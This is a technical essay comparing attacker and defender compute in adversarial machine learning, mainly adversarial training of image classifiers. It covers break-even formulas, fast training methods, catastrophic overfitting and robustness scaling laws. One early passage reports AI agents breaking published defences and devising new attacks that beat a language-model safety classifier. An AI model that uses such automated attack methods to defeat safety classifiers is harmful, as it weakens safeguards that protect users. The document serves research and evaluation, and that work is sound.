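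Salmani and colleagues give the example of a social network that filters explicit images. About half of the queries in a typical attack are images that the filter flags. If the network suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses it after about 20 posts. Earlier "stealthy" attacks try to avoid flagged queries but can make about a million unflagged ones for every hundred flagged. Salmani and colleagues calculate that those million posts would use up around 400 accounts at the site's limit of 2,400 posts a day. Their own method balances the two kinds of query and lowers the total cost by up to 40% in some settings. Even so, keeping the weights private and limiting queries may raise an attacker's costs more than adversarial training does.

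### The labour of adapting an attack

Someone also has to make the attack work against the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) contrasts image classifiers with ordinary computer security, where the best attacks still come mainly from human ingenuity. Against image classifiers, algorithms such as PGD need little compute and break defences far more effectively than any person could by hand. People still have to get the algorithm to run properly on an unfamiliar system, especially one with components that block or distort gradients.

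Adversarial training adds hardly any of this work. The finished network is an ordinary network with different weights, so standard attack software runs on it unchanged. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break published defences without help. It includes only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because they differ in how the developer trains the network but make no difference to someone testing it. The benchmark has 51 implementations taken from research code and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. An agent breaks a defence if it pushes accuracy below half of the accuracy on clean inputs.

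Language model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cheapest, broke 13% of the real implementations, at about $4 for each one broken. This excludes the researchers' labour, which included hours spent trying to get old code to run. The agents mostly failed at a similar stage, before the attack itself. The best agent in the first tests got usable gradients from only 22 of the 51 real defences and broke 11.

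Success rates rose quickly. In those first tests, from March 2025, the best single agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, and all the agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now. Agents have also begun to improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), they started from more than 30 published attacks on language models and devised new ones. The new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of test queries against one safety model, compared with at most 50% for the existing methods. The agents worked within a fixed compute budget for each evaluation, so the improvement came from better algorithms, not longer attacks.

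## The defender's fixed cost against the attacker's cost per attack

A developer does adversarial training once, while an attacker usually has to spend compute on every new input. A large adversarial training run on CIFAR-10 uses as much compute as about 67 million attacks. This ratio is only limited evidence of who has the advantage, because ordinary training also takes far more compute than an attack, and both sides can spread their compute over many uses.

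### The break-even number

Let P be the number of images shown during training, counting repeats. Let c_train be the compute per image shown and c_attack the compute for one attack. The training run then takes as much compute as N attacks, where

N = P × c_train / c_attack

Both costs are multiples of F, the FLOPs in one forward pass. If training takes t forward passes per image and an attack takes a, then c_train = tF and c_attack = aF. F cancels, which leaves

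N = P × t / a

The size of the network therefore doesn't matter. A larger network makes each training image and each attack more expensive by the same factor.

The largest datasets in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling experiments had 100 million images, and nearly all of their runs used each image only once. Their training takes 27 forward passes per image and a PGD-20 attack takes 40, so one pass through the 100 million images takes as much compute as N = 100 million × 27/40 = 67.5 million attacks. On a WideResNet-70-16, the training run takes about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and an attack takes about 3.1 × 10¹². On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, both figures are about 7.4 times lower, so N is the same.

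Some of this compute would have gone into ordinary training anyway. Ordinary training takes 3 passes per image and adversarial training adds 24, so the extra compute equals that of 60 million attacks. This assumes the developer would have shown an undefended network all 100 million images. If 5 million had been enough, the extra compute would equal that of 67.1 million attacks.

| Training run | Forward passes | Equivalent PGD-20 attacks | Equivalent FGSM attacks |
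|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5 million images | 15 million | 375,000 | 7.5 million |
| PGD-7, 5 million images | 85 million | 2.1 million | 42.5 million |
| TRADES with 10 steps, 100 million images | 2.7 billion | 67.5 million | 1.35 billion |
| The same run, extra compute only | 2.4 billion | 60 million | 1.2 billion |
| Record run, 500 million images | 13.5 billion | 337.5 million | 6.75 billion |

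Training the undefended network in the first row takes as much compute as 375,000 attacks on it. A large N is therefore normal for neural networks, and a large N in the other rows doesn't show that a defence is a poor use of compute. One reason N is large is that an attacker can work on one input at a time, as Marro and Lombardi point out in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023).

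Model size cancels only if P stays fixed, and a developer with more compute would normally increase both the network and the dataset. For one of their better sources of synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.56 and the best dataset size as compute to the power 0.43. With a hundred times the compute, the network should be about 13 times larger and the dataset about 7 times larger. Each attack then takes about 13 times as many FLOPs, but N still rises about sevenfold.

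The formula also assumes that the attacker computes gradients on the target network itself. An attacker who used a WideResNet-28-10 as a substitute for a WideResNet-70-16 could make about 500 million attempts with the compute used for the 100-million-image run, though fewer of them would succeed.

### Fixed and marginal costs

After training, further attacks require no additional compute from the defender, because the robust network classifies an image with the same single forward pass as an ordinary network of the same design. Comparing the compute for one training run with the compute for one attack therefore exaggerates the gap for a system that people attack constantly. A content filter that faced a million PGD-20 attacks a day would pass the break-even point of the 100-million-image run in 68 days.

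But that total may be spread over thousands of attackers, and the number of other attackers doesn't change how much each one has to spend. A person deciding whether to attack compares the cost of a few attempts with what a success would be worth. The defender's past spending affects that decision only if it made those attempts fail more often.

The defence adds no compute at inference only if the developer would have used the same network without it. Robust networks tend to be large. If a developer picks a WideResNet-70-16 over a WideResNet-28-10 for its robustness, each classification takes an extra 67 billion FLOPs, and after about 3.1 billion images this extra compute exceeds the compute used for training. Most of those images would come from ordinary users. Training a smaller network on more data can avoid some of the extra compute. Bartoldson and colleagues slightly exceeded the previous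 robustness record with 20% less compute for training and 70% less for inference.

The defender may also have to do more training when a new type of attack appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) starts with a network trained for 8.35 hours against attacks that limit the overall size of the change to an image. The network kept 69.7% accuracy against those attacks but only 2.1% against StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of altering pixel values directly. Training a new network on both types of attack took 23.7 hours, and 51.7% of images were still classified correctly under both attacks. Choosing between the attacks at random during training reduced the time to 10.9 hours and raised the figure to 52.2%. Fine-tuning the original network for 4 hours reached 51.3%, so covering one new type of attack still added about half of the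 original training time.

### Spreading the costs

An attacker can sometimes avoid computing a new perturbation for each input by using a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the network on many different images. Suppose computing it takes 10 gradient steps on each of 10,000 images, or 200,000 forward passes. Adding the finished perturbation to another image takes almost no compute, so if the attacker uses it on a million images, the attack takes 0.2 forward passes per image instead of 40. At that rate, the 100-million-image training run would take as much compute as attacking 13.5 billion images. However, a shared perturbation can't fool the network on more images than the best perturbation for each image would, and it may work on far fewer.

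Developers can share the compute used for adversarial training by publishing trained networks. RobustBench, a public benchmark, has a large repository of robust models that anyone can download. If a thousand developers use the same network, each one's share of the compute for the 100-million-image run equals that of 67,500 PGD-20 attacks. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* leaves the compute for generating synthetic images out of its totals, partly because many training runs can also reuse those images.

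But publishing a network's weights also gives every attacker its gradients. An adversarial image computed on the public copy will fool every system that runs the same network unchanged, so one attack computation can be used against many targets, just as one training run serves many users. A developer who trains privately must supply all the training compute but withholds the gradients.

### Three ratios that are easy to confuse

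People who say that adversarial training is expensive compared with attacks may have any of three ratios in mind.

| Ratio | Value for adversarial training | Depends on the number of attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training to ordinary training (the training multiplier) | 5.7 for PGD-7, 9 for TRADES with 10 steps | No |
| Attack on a defended network to attack on an undefended one | 1 per attempt, about 2 per success if the attacker can choose the image | No |
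| Total spending on defence to total spending on attacks | 67.5 million divided by the number of PGD-20 attacks, for the 100-million-image run | Yes |

The training multiplier compares adversarial training with ordinary training, both done by the defender, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone attacks the network. *Ignition Phase* (2025), for example, reports 123.85 seconds for an epoch of training a ResNet-50 against PGD-20 and 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch, a ratio of 6.4. Like other recent measurements, this ratio is lower than the one from counting passes, which here is 14.3.

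The ratio of the compute needed to attack a defended network to that needed for an undefended one is the closest equivalent to a work factor in cryptography. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) uses this kind of measure, assessing a defence partly by how much longer an attacker needs to break it. A longer cipher key raises the work factor enormously, but adversarial training barely changes the ratio for images that remain vulnerable.

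Some people describe adversarial training as an inverted asymmetry, meaning that the defender has to spend more than the attacker, the opposite of the situation in cryptography. That claim needs the ratio of total spending, and so it needs a number of attacks. With the 100-million-image run, it is true up to 67.5 million PGD-20 attacks and false beyond that. The other ratios can't settle it. Even if adversarial training made every attack a million times more expensive, the defender would still have spent more than the attackers until the 68th attack, and hardly anyone would call that a bad defence.­

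### Judging a defence by training time over attack time

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues at Umeå University have turned the comparison into a test for rejecting models. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (2024), they divide the training time per image by the average time an attacker needs to make the model fail, and call the result the TRASH score. In a follow-up, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), they write that a model scoring above 1 "can be discarded as ineffective".

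Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can estimate the attacker's time. S(t) is the probability that the model has not yet failed after t seconds of attack. The expected survival time is the area under S(t) from zero to t*, the longest time observed. This approach usefully expresses the attacker's and the defender's costs in the same unit. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that none of the popular robustness benchmarks count training compute.

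A score of 1 is hard to defend as a pass mark, partly because the two papers define training time per image differently. TRASHFIRE divides the time for the whole run by the number of training images, while the follow-up also divides by the number of epochs. For an ordinary network trained for 100 epochs and attacked with FGSM, training takes 300 forward passes per image over the whole run, or 3 per epoch, and the attack takes 2. The score is therefore 150 by TRASHFIRE's definition and 1.5 by the follow-up's. Against PGD-20, the scores would be 7.5 and 0.075, so the same network would fail one version of the test and pass the other.

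In the follow-up, training on an image took slightly longer than attacking it with FGSM, the only attack in the experiments. This is almost exactly what the count of passes predicts, and it would be true of nearly any neural network, regardless of how secure it is.

The score also penalises adversarial training. PGD-7 training raises the compute per image by a factor of 5.7, so the survival time must rise by the same factor to keep the score level. An attacker free to choose among images needs only about twice as much compute per success as before adversarial training, so the score gets worse even though the defended network is far more robust. A developer could improve the score simply by training for less time.

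Cutting off the survival time at t* can also make a network fail the test under a weak attack and pass it under a stronger one, because an image that survives the whole test counts as if it had lasted only until the test ended. Consider a network trained for 100 epochs against PGD-7, at 1,700 forward passes per image, with 44% of images surviving AutoAttack. With PGD-20, no image can last longer than 40 passes, so the score is at least 42. With AutoAttack, the surviving images alone bring the average to about 4,300 passes, and the score falls below 0.4.

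In TRASHFIRE, Meyers and colleagues justify the threshold by analogy with cryptography, where they say an algorithm usually counts as broken if an attack takes relatively little time. But that standard depends only on the attacker's time. A 40-bit key is too short because someone can find it quickly, regardless of how much computation it took to encrypt the message. Reporting the attack time and the training compute separately would fit the analogy better and let a developer decide whether the added protection is worth the extra compute.

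The experiments also provide little evidence about adversarial training, which TRASHFIRE left out because it takes so long to run. The defences it tested mostly alter a model's inputs or outputs, for example by adding noise. One finding that still applies is that deeper networks survived longer mainly because each pass through them took more time. Depth slows training too, so it should largely cancel out of the ratio, just as model size cancels out of the break-even formula.

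In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Charles Meyers (2025) summarises the follow-up as showing that models costing several dollars to train "can be compromised for mere pennies". This is plausible, because the cheapest GPU in the study rented for $0.81 an hour, so a penny bought 44 seconds, and each test attacked only 100 images. However, his summary compares the cost of a whole training run with that of a small number of attacks, whereas the TRASH score compares costs per image. Converting the score in TRASHFIRE to a comparison of total spending requires multiplying it by the number of training images and dividing by the number of attacked images.

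The thesis also argues that attackers have a scaling advantage because they can find adversarial examples in linear time, while model builders need polynomial time. The evidence comes from experiments on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose training compares examples in pairs. *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2024) says in its abstract that adversarial retraining increases compute "exponentially", but its analysis shows compute growing with the square of the number of examples. Adding an adversarial copy of every example doubles the dataset, so training takes about four times as much compute. Neural networks avoid this quadratic growth because developers train them on small batches and replace the clean images with attacked ones. Their training compute grows linearly with the number of images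 shown, just as the attacker's compute does with the number of images attacked.

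## Cheaper forms of adversarial training and how they fail

Most of the compute for PGD training goes into the attack steps, so researchers have tried to reduce the compute per step or take fewer steps. On small images, the best of these methods now come within half a percentage point of the robust accuracy of PGD training while taking about 40% as long. With these methods, however, robustness can collapse suddenly during training, and a developer who tests only with the training attack will see accuracy go up.

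### Reusing the backward pass

PGD training runs a backward pass for each attack step and another to update the weights. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues introduced "free" training, which uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Computing the weight gradients already carries the gradient back to the first layer, where one more multiplication gives the gradient for the image.

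On its own, this gives each image only one attack step. To add more steps, the developer trains on the same batch m times in a row, updating the weights and the perturbation each time. The final perturbation for one batch is the starting point for the next. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of iterations the same, and each iteration takes about as much compute as 3 forward passes, as in ordinary training.

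With m = 8, a CIFAR-10 network had 46.82% accuracy against PGD-20 after 785 minutes of training, about as long as ordinary training takes. Training with PGD-7 took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.84%. Clean accuracy fell as m rose, from 91.45% at m = 2 to 83.94% at m = 10.

### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, went back to training with a single attack step. The developer adds random noise within the budget to each image, takes one gradient step of 1.25ε, and clips the total perturbation to the budget. Each iteration takes as much compute as 5 forward passes, or 1.7 times as much as an ordinary training iteration.

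The random start was essential. A network trained with a step of ε from the unaltered image ended with 0.00% robust accuracy. With a random start, robust accuracy was 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 1.25ε raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 2ε, it fell to 0.00% again.

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with more than 80 hours for the original PGD-7 code. Most of that saving had nothing to do with the single step. They also used a different network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs. When they gave all three methods these advantages, the times to reach 45% were much closer:

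| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| "Free" training, m = 8 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| PGD-7 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

"Free" training had no advantage over PGD-7 here because it needed eight times as many epochs. The times per epoch fit the K + 1 rule almost exactly, which suggests the software didn't skip the weight gradients during the attack steps.

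A target of 45% also favors the single-step method. When Wong and colleagues trained for longer with the same speed-ups, PGD-7 reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while the single-step method reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. Their claim that a single step is as effective as PGD therefore holds against the 2017 results, but not against PGD training with the same speed-ups.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A sudden loss of robustness ruined some of Wong and colleagues' runs, and they named it catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a plain FGSM run in which this happened. Training went normally for about 23 epochs. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

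Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to the shape of the loss. FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is locally linear, meaning its gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. They measured local linearity with the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the image then gives almost no information about the loss a short distance away, so one long step usually lands on a point the model still classifies correctly. PGD recomputes the gradient after each short step and still finds points the model misclassifies.

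This is also why accuracy under FGSM does not reveal the collapse. *SORA* tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths and found that a step of 2/255 caused far more errors than a step of 6/255. The network had learned to classify the points where the training attack landed, but not those closer to the image. Accuracy under FGSM can even exceed clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse even in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small noise. When they set that filter to zero, the cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the problem to particular filters.

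The local-linearity account describes what goes wrong but not why training fails to correct it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches and compared them with a running average of the weights. Between two saved versions, accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy against PGD-10 stayed at 44–46% throughout.

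Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the path, but the network lost about three-quarters of its robust accuracy. Training follows the slope of the training loss, and there was hardly any slope here to bring the weights back. The training attack had also stopped working by this point, so the developer was in effect training on clean images while still using the compute of adversarial training.

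*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it had learned to share between classes. This is compatible with the other accounts, though the loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

A developer needs a reasonably strong attack to notice that a network has collapsed. In Pan's experiments, a collapsed network still had 86% accuracy against a weak three-step attack. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch catches most collapses and adds about 8% to the compute of single-step training on CIFAR-10.

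### Repairs and their price

The simplest fix is to keep the weights from just before the collapse. Wong and colleagues did this for plain FGSM and got 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.14%, about 14 points below that of their other networks.

A random start lets training work at larger perturbation budgets but doesn't prevent it from collapsing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. "Free" training and PGD-2 training also collapsed at larger budgets.

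Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that training needs varied perturbations from the whole allowed range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every perturbation in PGD-10 training to the edge of the budget, and robust accuracy barely changed (50.6%, compared with 50.5%). They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping makes perturbations shorter on average, which keeps them where the loss is closer to linear. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as FGSM with one when they stopped both runs early.

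But *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) got good results with longer perturbations. Its method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to 2ε to the image, takes a step of ε from there, and doesn't clip the result. With a budget ε of 8/255, a pixel can move by up to 24/255 during training. Removing the clipping and widening the noise were both necessary, and lengthening the step without noise still led to collapse. So perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. N-FGSM takes no more compute than plain FGSM, but it falls further behind PGD-10 training as the budget grows.

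Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own repair, GradAlign, acts on the loss directly. It adds a penalty proportional to

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. It prevented collapse even at 32/255. However, the penalty itself contains gradients, so the developer has to differentiate through a backward pass to reduce it. This made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and used up much of the saving over PGD.

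Another approach, FGSM-PGI, starts each attack from perturbations computed earlier in training, which takes extra memory instead of extra attack steps. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured its memory use on Tiny-ImageNet at 18.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.6 for plain FGSM. Storing one perturbation for every ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution would take about 770 gigabytes, at 4 bytes per value.

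*SORA*'s method adjusts the length of the step. Let g be the gradient before the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after the step. The next step length is

α* = α₀ / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

with a cap of 2ε. The constant α₀ is small, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the loss is linear, g′ equals g, the fraction is 1, and the formula calls for the longest allowed step. If the gradient changes along the way, the fraction usually falls and the step gets shorter. The weight update already provides nearly everything needed to compute g′, so the adjustment is almost free, but it takes effect one batch late.

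This flexibility matters on unfamiliar data. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, N-FGSM kept only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, while *SORA* kept 35.54% with the same settings it used everywhere else. A search over the settings of N-FGSM and other fast methods found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and standard datasets. *SORA* argues that tuning many fast methods takes a large amount of hidden compute, which is a fair complaint because every trial is another training run.

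Pan's repair follows from the finding about averaged weights. After each epoch, the developer measures accuracy against PGD-10 and, if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best, resets the weights to their running average. Pan combined this with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images. Processing the clean images brings the compute per iteration to roughly 8 forward passes, or 2.7 times that of ordinary training.

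This method reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training. Without the resets, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. A developer would then need two attempts on average, which would take 2.1 hours, about as long as PGD training.

None of the four runs with resets collapsed, but Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by an epoch, and the final robust accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

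### Twenty methods on equal terms

Papers on fast training often use different networks, schedules and data, which makes their results hard to compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods for their benchmark, published in April 2026. Every method trains the same network on each dataset (a ResNet-18 or a close variant) for 100 epochs with no extra data. The table gives the average robust accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs, for a budget of 8/255:

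| Method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 28,573 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 11,200 |
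| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 8,163 |
| "Free" training | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 21.76 ± 0.25 | 13.51 ± 0.12 | 8,293 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 8,129 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 19,270 |

LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent collapse, was 2.5 to 3 times faster than PGD on all three datasets and about equally robust. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so a comparison by another group would be useful. GradAlign took longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and was less robust.

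None of the fast methods beats PGD with weight averaging (the first row) on CIFAR-10. This is the fair comparison, because the fast methods also use weight averaging. Most of them do beat PGD without it, which reached only 44.33% in almost the same time.

NuAT, which penalises differences between the clean and attacked outputs across a whole batch, came second on CIFAR-10 but did very badly on the other two datasets. Pan later found that a similar penalty in his own method also had to be much weaker on CIFAR-100, where reducing its weight from 4 to 1 raised robust accuracy from 11.2% to 26.6%. He gives CIFAR-100 results for five values of this weight, and five runs of about an hour each take longer than two PGD runs.

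The average result for ELLE, which penalises departures from local linearity, is misleading. ELLE scored 32.46 ± 25.27 on CIFAR-10, which is what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce. Against PGD-10, however, it averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46, so the failed run must have looked robust under that attack. Pan and Yao used PGD-10 on held-out images to choose which version of each network to keep, and evidently did not detect the failure. Pan reports a similar case in which accuracy against PGD-10 stayed high on held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared. A developer who uses a fast method should therefore test the finished network with something like AutoAttack before relying on it.

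### Attacking fewer images and filling idle GPUs

Other speed-ups keep the multi-step attack but apply it to fewer images. BulletTrain attacks only the images estimated to be most influential, typically 20% to 40% of each batch, while DBAC picks images at random and increases their share over time. If PGD-10 is run on 30% of the images, the compute for an iteration averages 9 forward passes per image instead of 23, plus the compute needed to choose the images.

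This saves operations but not always time. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, found that four powerful GPUs could attack six batches with a small network in about the same time as one, because fixed overheads took up most of the time. Their method, AttackRider, attacks several batches together and then updates the weights one batch at a time. If an attack takes σ times as long as an update and b batches share it, training speeds up by a factor of

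b(σ + 1)/(σ + b)

For σ = 10 and b = 4, this is 3.1. Zhan and colleagues measured a speed-up of 3.45 when they combined the method with BulletTrain on CIFAR-10. The later batches in each group get slightly outdated perturbations, but robustness was comparable. The number of operations stays the same, so there is little to gain on a network large enough to fill the GPU with less than a full batch. A WideResNet-34-10 filled a single RTX 4090 with an eighth of a batch.

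A developer can also start with ordinary epochs and switch to adversarial training later. *Ignition Phase* reports that this saves 8% to 25%, with equal or better robustness. If compute is measured by the number of passes, replacing 10% to 30% of the epochs in a PGD-10 run with ordinary ones would save 9% to 26%.

### The effect on the gap

Adversarial training methods that use less compute narrow the gap between defender and attacker only by reducing the defender's compute, since each attack attempt takes as much as before. Single-step training on 5 million images takes as much compute as 625,000 PGD-20 attacks, compared with 2.1 million for PGD-7 training and 375,000 for ordinary training. If the network has collapsed, though, an attacker can make it misclassify almost any image despite the compute spent on training.

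The evidence for these savings is weaker for larger perturbation budgets and larger images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.24% robust accuracy from single-step training with a random start and early stopping, compared with 30.65% from PGD-10 training. On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues got 17.12% from N-FGSM and 0.08% from plain FGSM, but they didn't train a PGD network for comparison.

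Pan and Yao's benchmark stops at a budget of 8/255 and at images 64 pixels wide. *SORA* tests larger images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its method kept 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM and 0.00% for plain FGSM. Single-step training can therefore give some robustness on larger photographs, but the best of these three models still misclassifies more than 81% of images under attack.

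## How much robustness extra training compute buys for image classifiers

Extra training compute still makes image classifiers more robust, but each gain takes a lot of compute. Near the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%, raising robust accuracy by one percentage point takes roughly two to four times the compute, based on curves that two research groups fitted to hundreds of training runs. The later group also predicts a ceiling near 90%, which seems partly due to attacks altering some images so that people misclassify them too.

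### A power law with a tiny exponent

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes 320 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU-hours. The networks ranged from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, and the training attacks from 1 step to 10. Some runs lasted 100 epochs and others 400, some used plain PGD training and others TRADES, and some added a million synthetic images. The researchers divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

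robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × C^0.01

where C is the training compute. The unit is apparently trillions of FLOPs, since the formula gives accuracies far above the measured ones if C is in single FLOPs.

Doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01, or 1.007, which would take a network from 60% to 60.4%. Raising accuracy from 70% to 71% takes (71/70)^(1/0.01), or about 4.1, times as much compute.

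That factor of four is uncertain. The published exponent has one significant digit, so the fitted value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, and the extra point could take anywhere from 2.6 to 17 times the compute. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, so any statement about 70% is an extrapolation. The fit explains about three-quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76) and has no confidence intervals, because repeating every run would have taken too much compute.

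A failed replication is an even bigger problem for the law. One configuration used a recipe for which another group had reported 63.58%, but it reached only 59.92%. The researchers checked their code and settings and couldn't find the cause. By their formula, closing that gap with compute would take about 375 times as much. The study's compute varied only about a hundredfold, so some unknown implementation detail affected the result more than that entire range of compute did.

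### A law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss instead of the accuracy, and separated the effects of network size, data quantity and data quality. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets that differed in size and quality. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic images with those of real ones and is 0 for a perfect match. Their generators' scores ranged from 1.65 for the best to 35.54 for the worst.

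With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, their main formula simplifies to

L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third doesn't depend on the size of the network or dataset, but it rises when the synthetic images are worse. Worse images also lower the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

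This loss converts linearly to accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. An infinitely large network trained on unlimited perfect data would have a loss of 0.48, which gives a predicted plateau of about 90% accuracy. With images from the best generator, the third term is 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%.

The formula works well a little beyond the data behind it. The record network, which took over 10²¹ FLOPs to train, used about six times the compute of the largest run in the main fit. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, and the published constants give 73.7%. The match is a bit lucky, because the formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. Still, the same calculation shows where the missing 26 points come from:

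| Source of the shortfall | Loss | Points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remains even with perfect data and unlimited scale | 0.48 | 10.2 |
| Imperfect synthetic images | 0.08 | 6.1 |
| Limited number of images | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| Limited network size | 0.06 | 4.4 |

More training compute can reduce only the last two rows, which add up to 10 points. Even with the best split between network size and data, halving them takes about 365 times the compute.

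Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data. That is 700 million times the compute of their record run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class GPUs. I would not rely on the exponent, because 10³⁰ FLOPs is about four billion times the compute of the largest run in the main fit.

 By the published constants, the curve has reached about 89% at that point and never quite gets to 90%.

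The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas to their runs, and the predictions for 10²⁵ FLOPs with one of the better generators convert to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The 88% comes from a power law with no floor under the loss. The other two include a floor, and with perfect data their plateaus are about 90% and 87%.

### Why the two studies differ

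The two laws imply different prices for one more point of robust accuracy. In this table, the second law assumes the best available synthetic images and the best split between network size and data:

| Gain in robust accuracy | Compute multiplier, power law | Compute multiplier, law with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 71% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 75% to 76% | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 80% to 81% | 3.5 | 15 |
| 85% to 86% | 3.2 | out of reach |

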